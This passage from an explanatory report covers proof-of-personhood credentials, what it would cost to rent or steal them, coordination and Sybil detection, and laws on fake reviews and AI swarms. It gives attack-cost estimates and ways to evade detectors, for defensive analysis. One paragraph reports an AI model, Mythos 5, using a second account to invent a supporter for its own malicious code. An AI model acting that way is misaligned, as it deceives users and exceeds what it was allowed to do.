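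| State document or wallet | People without official papers, about 850 million worldwide | The state, and any issuer that relies on its documents | Another person's papers, or a corrupt official | EU wallets due on 24 December, mostly not ready |
| Simultaneous gatherings | People who can't travel or are busy at that hour | Local organisers, whom anyone can check by counting the crowd | Another person's attendance | No large-scale use |
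| Trusted device | People without a recent device | The manufacturer | Another device | Already in use on Apple devices |

World, a project co-founded by OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman, scans people's irises with a device called the Orb. Thubron explains in *Sam Altman's iris-scanning World project wants a billion users* that the Orb turns an infrared image into a code and compares that code with those of everyone already enrolled. If there is no match, the person receives a World ID. World says it doesn't keep the images unless the user agrees.

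World had more than 39 million users by July 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *Sam Altman-Backed World Turns 3*, but Orbs had verified only about 18 million of them, or about one person in 450 worldwide. Biometric Update's *World shifts from crypto identity experiment to enterprise proof-of-humanity* reports that the company behind the Orb has laid off staff and plans to shrink in most of its markets, so enrolling will probably become harder in many countries.

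EU law requires every member state to offer at least one digital identity wallet, an app that holds official credentials. According to Legal 500's *European Digital Identity Wallets* (2026), using a wallet is voluntary, member states have until 24 December 2026 to offer one, and certain private services must accept the wallets a year later.

Most countries will miss the date. El Español's *La cartera de identidad digital europea no llegará por Navidad* (2026) reports that in October only Italy, Greece and Denmark said they could launch on time. Six others had test versions, 17 were still working on theirs, and Bulgaria said it would be late. Sweden doesn't expect to release a wallet before 2028, according to Biometric Update's *EUDI Wallet deadline nears as Europe’s rollout picture remains uneven*. In November, the European Commission's website listed no national wallet as certified. Biometric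 Update's *EUDI Wallets on track for uneven launch and hesitant relying parties* quotes an industry expert who thinks full certification could take until late 2027.

Even a finished wallet isn't yet a personhood credential. Its identity data must be unique within its country, but current specifications let a user hold several pseudonyms at one site and delete them (Porcelli, 2026, *Clear Human Web*). A banned user could delete one and return under another.

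Porcelli proposes putting an issuer between the wallet and the sites. The issuer checks the wallet and signs a fixed number of anonymous tokens without being able to see them, and the user spends one to start a session on a site. But the issuer can only count tokens per pseudonym. If the limit is 100, someone who uses ten pseudonyms can get 1,000 tokens by approving ten requests on a phone. Limiting each person to one pseudonym would prevent this, and the wallet's designers consider such a limit necessary in the long run, but no wallet has it yet.

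In Ford's pseudonym parties, people collect their tokens in person, so getting a second token requires a second person to attend. Ford prefers this to identity documents because the right to take part then doesn't depend on papers that can be lost or stolen. In *Proof-of-Personhood*, Borge, Kokoris-Kogias and colleagues proposed using personhood instead of mining or deposits to secure a digital currency.

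If a monthly party takes two hours including travel, each honest member spends 24 hours a year proving that they are a person. Parties in different cities also have to close their doors at about the same time, or someone could attend two.

Some phones and computers support device attestation, in which they produce a manufacturer's signature showing that they are genuine. Apple devices already use this to skip CAPTCHAs on some websites. Porcelli stresses that the signature does not show whether a person is there. Even if a site allowed only one account per device, an operator could reverse the poll of 600 against 400 by buying 201 used phones, for about $10,000 if they cost $50 each, and could reuse the phones in the next poll.

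### Hiring the holders

An operator who can't forge credentials can pay people for the use of theirs. With one account per person, the operator needs 10,000 willing holders to cast 10,000 votes.

There is no reliable market price for a holder's help, but people have already enrolled for modest sums. In Biometric Update's *World ID makes case for enterprise-scale authentication, but some aren’t buying it*, Matt Moynahan, head of the security company GetReal, gives the example of a 19-year-old in Nairobi who signs up for $40 in tokens. The table compares that figure with the phone prices given earlier.

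| Attack | Identities needed | Cost with phone numbers | Cost with hired holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push one Community Note over the threshold | 10 | $30 | $400 |
| Reverse the poll of 600 against 400 | 201 | $52 | $8,040 |
| Reach the tipping point in a forum of 900 | 300 | $78 | $12,000 |
| Cast 10,000 votes | 10,000 | $2,600 | $400,000 |

An operator who hires people must also trust them to keep the secret. If one recruit in 1,000 tells a journalist, an operator with 10,000 recruits should expect ten leaks, and the chance of no leaks is about 1 in 22,000. An operator who needs only ten recruits has a 99 per cent chance of no leaks. Credentials therefore protect a national petition much better than a single Community Note or a small poll.

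The operator can lower these costs by reusing people and accounts. A credential opens an account on every site that accepts it, so if the operator uses the same 10,000 people on ten sites, the cost falls to $4 per account. If the holders give up their accounts permanently, the operator can also use them in every later vote. An issuer can prevent this by requiring holders to prove again at short intervals that they are present. Monthly gatherings already require this, so the operator would have to pay 10,000 people to turn up every month.

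Adler and colleagues reply that a limit of one credential per person makes holders reluctant to sell, because they can't replace it. Porcelli makes a similar point about sites that allow one visitor per person, where the seller and the buyer can't both be present. The limit should deter people who use the site, but someone who has never heard of a forum loses nothing by selling their place on it.

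The best evidence on rental comes from Idena, a blockchain network that gave accounts to people who passed tests at set times. *Compressed to 0* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) found that hidden pools of accounts soon formed, most of them run by "puppeteers" who at best paid people to keep passing the tests. The paper reports that by May 2022, 23 entities, less than 0.6 per cent of those on the network, controlled at least 40 per cent of the accounts and received about 48 per cent of the rewards.

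Idena was unusually easy to exploit in this way because it paid people for having an account. If an account earns $5 a month and its holder will lend it for $3, a puppeteer with 1,000 accounts makes $2,000 a month and can spend it on recruiting more. A poll or a review site doesn't pay its users, so an attacker there has to bring money from outside. Idena is therefore a warning mainly for systems that combine proof of personhood with an income or a share of a common fund.

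Counting people protects a vote only if many of them take part. Otherwise, voting by person can be cheaper to attack than voting by token. Suppose BonkDAO had kept its 1 per cent approval threshold but counted its members, of whom there were about 18,000. An attacker would have needed 180 approvals, which would have cost $7,200 at $40 per recruit. The actual attacker's tokens probably cost about $400,000 after resale.

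### Stolen credentials

A thief who controls someone's key can act as that person until the credential expires or the issuer cancels it. Checking the holder's face at each use would make this harder. According to *BioBind* (2026), World's face check runs on the user's own phone, and a draft alternative would run it in a sealed part of a cloud server. The server version would probably be harder to fool with a tampered phone, but it would have access to raw images of people's faces.

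Thieves can also steal the documents that people enrol with. *More than 170M ID scans for sale on dark web* (McConvey, 2026) reports a breach allegedly traced to the company IDScan.net. An issuer that accepts a photo of a document and a selfie would be very vulnerable, because AI can now produce a matching selfie. Modern passports are safer because their chips hold digitally signed data that a scan of the page doesn't reproduce. If a thief enrols in someone's name, the real person may lose their only credential.

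### When a verified person lets an AI act

A personhood credential doesn't stop its holder from letting an AI write every post. Adler and colleagues count this as a benefit, because a site could admit AI assistants backed by a real person and suspend that person's credential if the assistant misbehaves. World introduced a tool for this in March 2026. Singal (2026) reports in *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* that World's new service for banks also verifies AI agents.

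The protection comes from limiting how many accounts each person can have. Mythos 5 needed a second account to invent a supporter for its malicious code on GitHub. If every GitHub account had required a credential, and the model had been using its operator's, it would have had to steal or borrow another person's credential to endorse its own code.

The limit does much less to prevent persuasion. The University of Zurich team replied to 1,061 Reddit posts over about four months, fewer than ten a day, so one verified account could have posted every reply. But the team couldn't have used as many invented identities, because one account couldn't plausibly have claimed them all.

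### Power, anonymity and exclusion

An issuer can refuse people, cancel credentials, or create extra ones for its own use. If World secretly added 10,000 false entries to a list of 18 million, they would make up one entry in 1,800, and outsiders would struggle to find them. Ford's gatherings are easier to audit because anyone can count the crowd.

Adler and colleagues therefore recommend several competing issuers, so that nobody depends on one. This weakens the limit on accounts. If a site accepts five issuers and a person can enrol with all of them, 2,000 people can cast 10,000 votes. A dishonest issuer does more damage, because it can give credentials to fake people, and every site that accepts its credentials will admit those fake people until the site stops trusting the issuer. Competition also means some issuers will fail. Larkin and DiResta (2026), in *A Landscape Survey of Private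 Digital Credentials*, warn that users may have to keep identities with several providers and find a replacement when one closes.

Dissidents face greater risks. A government that issues credentials can withhold them from its critics, and in Porcelli's design it could learn who holds tokens and how often they collect them, but not which sites they visit. If only four people collect tokens at 9.00 and a critical post appears at 9.01, an issuer and a site working together can narrow the author down to those four. To prevent this, Porcelli proposes that users collect tokens well in advance. Users need separate software, such as the anonymity network Tor, to hide their network addresses.

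Today's EU wallets offer less protection than these designs. Germany's first version won't support pseudonymous logins, and a study for the national consumer federation found that colluding services could link a user's activity over time, according to Biometric Update's *Germany’s EUDI Wallet push highlights Europe’s implementation gap*.

A strict limit of one account per person also prevents people from using separate pseudonyms, a protection that doesn't depend on cryptography. Someone who discusses politics under one name and their health under another couldn't do both on the same site. Adler and colleagues leave open whether people should have a right to several verified pseudonyms for some purposes.

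Others may ignore people who lack credentials. Besides the 850 million people with no official papers, Adler and colleagues cite an estimate that 3.3 billion have no official digital identity usable for online transactions. They suggest requiring credentials only for certain features, not for a site's basic service. A forum could let anyone post but count only verified votes. Its votes would be harder to forge but would represent only the members who had managed to enrol.

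### Regulators and the iris

By April 2026, World faced bans or enforcement in Spain, Germany, Brazil, Hong Kong, Portugal, Kenya and South Korea. Thubron adds Indonesia to the list and gives privacy as the main reason. Unlike a leaked password, a person's irises can't be changed. Paying people to enrol is a separate worry, because someone who needs $40 enough to have their eyes scanned may also be willing to rent out the resulting ID.

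Regulators have since lifted some of the restrictions, and a personhood credential doesn't have to involve biometrics. Adler and colleagues don't endorse any particular system. They disclose that Altman leads OpenAI, where three of them worked, and co-founded the company behind World.

The EU wallets can't yet limit people to one account, and the gatherings have never been held at scale. So a global platform that wanted to strictly limit each person to one account in 2026 would have to rely mainly on World, the system regulators have opposed most.

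### What a valid proof shows about a post

A valid proof shows that a distinct person enrolled with an issuer and that whoever sent the proof had access to that person's key. It doesn't show who is using the account, who wrote a post, or whether the key's owner believes it. As Porcelli notes, a machine may have written a page that a person vouches for.

Even so, such proof would have stopped some of the largest known forgeries. The student who flooded the net neutrality consultation under invented names could have sent only one comment, and the broadband industry's campaign would have needed the cooperation of every person it named.

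Proof that each account belongs to a person wouldn't stop real people from voting as a bloc, as Shadow of Ezra's Telegram subscribers apparently did against a Community Note. It also wouldn't make their judgments independent. If 10,000 verified people ask the same AI model which product is best and post its answer as their own, the site will have collected little more than one independent opinion.

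### Platforms that now ask for proof

World ID's partners include Tinder, Zoom, the electronic signature company DocuSign and the login provider Okta, and some concert ticket sales use it too. Zoom participants who enrol can get a badge on their video, which helps against deepfake callers. World counted 150 million uses of its credentials by April 2026 and more than 475 million proofs by July, though the two figures may not measure the same thing. Neither figure measures how many fake accounts the system has kept out.

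Jacobs's *Reddit cracks down on bots with new labels and human verification* reports that Reddit removes about 100,000 bot or spam accounts a day and asks for proof only when an account shows signs of automation. It accepts World ID, passkeys (logins stored on a device and usually unlocked with a fingerprint, face or PIN) and Apple's Face ID. Biometric Update's *Reddit CEO weighs biometrics, passkeys for proof of personhood* quotes Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, calling such checks "the most lightweight way" to confirm that someone is there. MediaPost's *X Asks Flagged Accounts To Prove Their Humanness* (2026) reports that X has also begun to test accounts that it flags.

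A fingerprint or face unlock shows that a person is present, but not whether they have already unlocked other accounts. If each check takes ten seconds, one person could unlock 200 accounts in about 33 minutes. These checks make fully automated accounts less convenient to run, but they don't limit each person to one account.

Checking only suspicious accounts spares most users the trouble, but it makes the system depend on detection again. Reddit's filters hid 21 of the Zurich team's 34 accounts, and a check triggered by the same filters might have missed the other 13. Checking every account would cover them, but it would also burden millions of real users, many of whom might leave. Half the respondents in the Pew Research Center's survey refused an identity check. A personhood credential requires less at each use, but people still have to enrol with an issuer first.

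## What can platforms and lawmakers do without checking who is human?

A platform can look for fake accounts without asking anyone to prove who they are. In coordination detection, it looks for similarities between accounts instead of judging each one separately. Each of the 201 accounts that reversed the online poll might look ordinary on its own, but they may all have registered in the same week and voted the same way within an hour.

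### Comparing accounts with one another

Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, describe a general method that many later detectors resemble:

1. Choose a trace that accounts leave behind, such as the links they share, the order of their hashtags, their images or their posting times.
2. Measure how similar each pair of accounts is on that trace.
3. Connect the pairs that are too similar for coincidence.
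4. Examine the clusters of connected accounts.

They used it to find networks of Twitter accounts in campaigns about US elections, the Hong Kong protests, the Syrian civil war and cryptocurrency prices.

If 1,000 links are circulating and two accounts each share ten of them at random, the chance that they have at least five in common is about one in 130 million. An overlap of that size would suggest coordination if people chose links at random, but they don't. If five of the links led every news site that morning, thousands of strangers might have shared them all.

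The result therefore depends on what counts as coincidence. Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026), in *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, tried four definitions on 26 known influence operations. For each definition, they shuffled the times of the accounts' actions but preserved a different part of the original pattern, such as people's daily routines or the burst of activity around a viral post. They then counted how often the shuffled accounts acted as close together as the real ones had.

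They divided the operations into 199 data sets, each covering one type of action, such as reposting. The hidden group should have been easy to find in 84 per cent of them under the loosest definition, and in 36 per cent under the definition that allowed for viral posts.

Their software also found a suspiciously dense cluster in almost every data set, whether or not the cluster was the operation. When they combined all types of action, typically only 4 to 22 per cent of the accounts that one method picked out belonged to the operation, depending on the definition, even though they had told the method how many accounts to look for.

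Small groups are much harder to find than large ones. By the paper's formulas, a group of 100 among 10,000 accounts is easy to find if its members typically act so close together that independent accounts would do the same about one time in seven. For a group of ten, the members have to act so close together that independent accounts would do the same only about one time in 180,000. An operator could therefore hide a large set of accounts by dividing it into small groups with nothing in common, though each group would then have less influence.

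### Tests against AI-written accounts

Operators can use AI to avoid some of these traces, for example by rewording every message. *TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) measured the effect by adding invented campaigns to real data from up to 195 public channels on the messaging service Telegram, many of which covered the wars in the Middle East. In most tests, ten false channels each published ten ordinary AI-written posts a day as cover, plus four that pushed the campaign's claim. The researchers posted nothing on Telegram.

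The table shows how often each detector rated a randomly chosen campaign channel as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would score 0.5.

| What the detector compares | Careless campaign | More careful campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | 1.00 (copied posts) | 0.36 to 0.53 (reworded posts) |
| Timing | 0.95 to 0.97 (all within five minutes) | 0.42 to 0.54 (spread over six hours) |
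| Shared links | 1.00 (same link) | No better than chance (no link) |
| Similar wording | 0.86 to 0.93 (reworded claims about a named group) | 0.74 to 0.80 (vague claims) |
| Similar meaning | 1.00 (four campaign posts a day) | 0.87 to 0.94 (one vague post a day) |

Software that compares meaning did best, and it still worked when half the channels wrote in Russian and half in English. Against the quiet campaigns, an analyst who checked the ten channels it ranked most suspicious would have found, on average, at most one campaign channel, even though its scores there also look good.

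The main drawback is false alarms. To catch eight of ten campaign channels, the software flagged at most 0.3 per cent of real channels when the campaign posted four times a day. For the quiet campaign that was hardest to detect, it flagged 16.6 per cent of real channels, about 32 of 195, so four in five flagged channels were real.

The error rate also varied between communities. The software wrongly flagged 30 per cent of "alternative geopolitics" channels and 27 per cent of those aligned with Iran, but 2 per cent of Palestinian and Arab channels and none of the eight Israeli ones. Some of these groups are small, so the exact rates are uncertain. Antonakaki and Ioannidis say this happens because channels in some communities relay the same sources and so resemble one another.

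They then repeated the test in a simulation where AI also ran the ordinary channels. Every detector failed, because the ordinary channels scored about 40 times higher for similarity than real ones do. That is partly a flaw of the simulation, since every channel used the same model and reacted to the same news. But if more people use AI to write their own posts, ordinary channels on real platforms may also become more similar, which would make a campaign stand out less.

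Detectors that judge accounts one at a time have trouble with bots that adapt. In the five-day experiment that La Gatta and colleagues analysed, detectors trained on older collections of bots classified only 39 to 56 per cent of accounts correctly, and one labelled every account a bot. Pooling participants' reports gave 65 per cent accuracy, although nobody reported 38 of the 80 bots. Retraining the detectors on accounts from the same experiment helped a lot, but a platform can do that only after identifying part of a campaign.

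A bot detector's accuracy on standard test data is a poor guide to its performance on a live platform. *TRACE-Bot* (2026) reports a peak accuracy of 98.46 per cent at detecting AI-driven bots. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) warns that bot-detection scores are often inflated because researchers pick the human accounts at random. It recommends comparing bots with people who post just as often, because those people are harder to distinguish from bots.

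Simple detectors are still worth running because many operators of coordinated accounts don't take simple precautions to avoid detection. *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential* (2026) studies 734,173 coordinated Chinese-language accounts that published 495 million posts on X between May 2024 and March 2026. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok* (2025) describes a group of accounts, most with usernames ending in "family", that posted duplicate videos selling both Republican and Democratic merchandise.

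### Why genuine campaigns set off the alarm

Suppose a nurses' union asks 5,000 members to post about pay at noon on Friday, with a link to a petition and some suggested wording. Their posts will match in time, text, link and meaning, so all five detectors in the table are likely to flag them. An AI swarm that spreads reworded posts without a link over the afternoon would evade at least three of them.

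*Structure and Context of Retweet Coordination in the 2022 U.S. Midterm Elections* (2025) searched for accounts with suspiciously similar retweets. The cluster with the most suspects was promoting K-pop bands for music awards, and on the surface the suspects behaved much like the other fans.

People can also act alike without any plan. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) points to memes and viral trends, which draw many people to the same content at once. Coordinated activity isn't always automated, either. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025) gives the examples of harmless fan groups and harassment by trolls, both of which people run by hand.

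Similar behaviour alone can't show whether one operator controls a group of accounts, because people in real grassroots movements can also behave alike. Schroeder and colleagues expect operators to exploit this by training AI swarms to imitate the statistical patterns of those movements.

When a campaign succeeds, it becomes harder to tell its members from the people it has persuaded. In the simulation by Antonakaki and Ioannidis, ordinary channels that followed campaign channels began to repeat the campaign's claims in their own words, and the software flagged some of them as members. They suggest also using other evidence, such as an account's history and who influenced whom.

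Detectors may also raise more false alarms in some languages than in others. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which focuses on Africa, recommends testing detectors separately for each language and dialect, with local speakers checking idioms and coded expressions. An average error rate across languages could hide a very high rate for a small language community.

### Following trust through friendships

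Another kind of defence looks at who an account's friends are rather than what it posts. It assumes that an operator can create any number of fake accounts and make them befriend one another, but few real people will accept a stranger's friend request. If so, the fake accounts form a region of the network with only a few links to everyone else.

*SybilGuard* (Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues, 2006) proposed an early version, which follows a random route of friendships from each account. A route that starts from an honest user will probably stay among honest users, and two such routes will probably cross (*The Art of Social Bots*, 2019). Routes that start from fake accounts mostly stay among the fakes.

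SybilRank, from Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues, in *Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services*, ranks every account on a network:

1. The operator of the network gives a stock of trust to a few accounts that it knows are honest.
2. In each round, every account divides its trust equally among its friends.
3. After a few rounds, the operator stops and divides each account's trust by its number of friends.
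4. Staff inspect the accounts with the lowest scores.

The operator has to stop early, because after many rounds every account would have the same score.

For example, suppose four real people, Eva, Femi, Grace and Hugo, are all friends with one another. An attacker creates four fake accounts that are also all friends, and Hugo accepts a friend request from one of them. The network gives Eva 100 units of trust and stops after three rounds. The table compares the result with a case where each fake account is friends with a different real person.

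| | Score of the real accounts | Score of the fake accounts |
|---|---|---|
| One fake has a real friend | 6.2 to 7.4 | 0.7 to 1.4 |
| Each fake has a real friend | 2.3 to 3.9 | 2.3 to 3.9 |

With one link between the groups, any cutoff between 1.4 and 6.2 separates them perfectly. With four links, no cutoff works, because the fake that befriended Eva scores the same as her three real friends and higher than Eva herself.

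When SybilRank scored accounts at Tuenti, a Spanish social network with 11 million users, almost all of the 50,000 accounts with the lowest scores were fake, as were about 90 per cent of the lowest 200,000. Only about 5 per cent of the accounts that Tuenti's staff inspected after user reports were fake, so checking the lowest-ranked accounts was a much better use of their time.

Cao and colleagues designed SybilRank for fake accounts that attackers make in bulk, with too little effort to win many real friends. Other researchers doubted that assumption early on. *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild* (2011) examined it using fake accounts found on the Chinese network Renren, and Cao and colleagues cite an analysis of 660,000 Renren fakes that had not formed tight clusters. *SybilFence* (Cao and Yang, 2013) notes that fakes can escape detection by soliciting many friendships with real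 users. *Íntegro* (2017) makes the same objection and tries to predict which real users will accept fakes as friends.

AI makes it much cheaper to befriend real people. If befriending someone takes 100 messages, writing them would cost about $22 by hand and 15 cents with AI, at the prices per comment given earlier. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), participants chatted with an AI and a human, both following the same romance-scam script. They trusted the AI more and sent it 70 to 80 per cent of their messages.

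People may accept an account even when they suspect it is an AI. In *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025), participants chose to follow an AI account that gave accurate information, even though they were aware of its presence.

A network can make friendships harder to fake by counting only those between people who have put each other in their circles of close contacts, as Cao and colleagues suggest. An AI account could still earn a place in someone's circle by chatting with them for months. The method also needs a network of mutual friendships, which an online poll or a review site usually doesn't have. According to Prost, fakes attached to the fringes of a network can also defeat many of these methods.

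### Defences that Schroeder and colleagues propose

Schroeder and colleagues want to raise the cost of running a swarm and the risk of getting caught. They don't expect any detector to stop every swarm. They propose stronger proof that accounts belong to people, along with several measures that don't require such proof.

Schroeder and colleagues want platforms to run detectors on live traffic that check whether accounts act independently, and to let the public audit those detectors. This approach wouldn't require anyone to rule on whether a post is true. They doubt that platforms would do this voluntarily, because fake accounts inflate the activity figures that bring in revenue. They also worry that a government could use a badly written mandate to punish platforms it dislikes. They therefore suggest commercial penalties, such as removing noncompliant platforms from app stores or advertising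 markets.

Audits are probably the most useful of these proposals, because users can't see a detector's false alarms and the platform has little reason to publish them. An audit could report false alarms separately for each language and political community. But the detector's exact workings should stay secret, as with the tests for AI on survey panels.

Schroeder and colleagues also recommend testing detectors against simulated swarms. The Telegram study suggests doing this in real data, because a simulated crowd can make every detector look useless.

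For users, they propose optional "AI shields" that label posts likely to come from a swarm and let people hide them. The score for how likely a post is to come from a swarm could be calculated on the user's device to protect privacy. They warn that a swarm could abuse the system by reporting its opponents and approving its own posts. False alarms may be the bigger problem, so labels make more sense for loud campaigns than for quiet ones.

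An "AI Influence Observatory" would link universities, charities and international bodies so they could share evidence and publish verified reports of incidents. Each organisation now sees only part of an influence operation. OpenAI can read what an operator asks ChatGPT to write, while a social network can see who read the posts. The observatory would depend on platforms handing over data, and governments would probably dispute any report that blamed them.

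Another proposal is for platforms to pay nothing for content that malicious swarms promote, discount fake engagement when they rank posts, and publish audited figures on bot traffic. Withholding payment should deter people who fake engagement for profit, such as the TikTok merchandise sellers or those who collect royalties on fake music streams. A government running a swarm doesn't need the revenue but does need an audience, so a lower ranking would hurt it too. Both penalties work only after the platform has identified the fake activity.

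The most controversial proposal is to answer swarms with defensive AI agents that post counter-messages labeled with their sender. Schroeder and colleagues call this "perhaps the most perilous countermeasure" because a government could use such agents to suppress dissent or support itself. They would allow it only in response to a verified campaign, with independent oversight and public criteria for what counts as manipulation. Too many counter-messages could also drown out the people they are meant to protect.

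Some evidence suggests the idea could work. In the 2025 experiment, participants who followed the accurate AI account tended to move closer to the truth, but that account wasn't competing with a hostile swarm. Schroeder and colleagues expect honest agents to be at a disadvantage, because outrage spreads more easily than calm correction and honest agents can't pretend to be someone else.

Some systems can rely less on detection by choosing participants at random. Community Notes does this for some ratings, and address-based polls choose their respondents this way.

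### What the law requires

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, has had a rule against fake reviews in force since 21 October 2024. According to Inside Privacy's *FTC Issues Warning Letters for Violations of Consumer Reviews Rule*, the rule also bans undisclosed reviews by company insiders, paying for reviews that express a particular opinion, suppressing negative reviews, and misleading indicators of social media influence.

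The maximum penalty is $53,088 per violation. If the FTC counted each review separately, a seller with 100 fake reviews could be fined up to $5.3 million. Writing them with AI would cost about 15 cents, so the fine can deter a seller even if the chance of getting caught is small.

The FTC was slow to start enforcing its Consumer Review Rule. It took its first public step on 22 December 2025, when it sent warning letters to ten companies. KJK's *FTC Consumer Review Rule Enforcement* (2026) notes that the agency didn't name them. Venable's *FTC Signals Heightened Enforcement of New Consumer Review Rule* (2025) notes that the letters are not formal findings of liability.

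The FTC has also cancelled its own settlement with Rytr, a company that allegedly sold an AI tool for generating consumer reviews (DLA Piper, 2025). The rule still applies to a business that posts fake reviews, whatever tool it uses. But it covers only commerce, so it offers little help against a political swarm.

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide AI systems for direct contact with people, and not only in commerce, to make sure users know they are dealing with a machine, unless that is obvious. As adopted in 2024, the Act applies this duty from 2 August 2026. It also requires disclosure of AI-written text published to inform the public about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

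These duties should change how honest companies present their chatbots. They will do much less to expose a swarm, because an operator who invents 1,000 people does not intend to label them and can run a downloadable model that has no built-in notice. A campaign that reviews its posts before publishing them could also claim the exemption for reviewed text.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks their services pose to elections and public debate, including risks from fake accounts and automated manipulation, and to take reasonable steps to reduce them. These platforms must also pay for an independent audit every year and give approved researchers access to data, which is close to what Schroeder and colleagues want. Fines can reach 6 per cent of worldwide turnover.

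A platform is also much easier to punish than an anonymous operator in another country. In December 2024, the European Commission opened an investigation into how TikTok had handled the risk of coordinated manipulation around Romania's presidential election. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million under the same law, partly because anyone could buy a "verified" badge without X meaningfully checking who they were, and partly because X had made it hard for researchers to get data.
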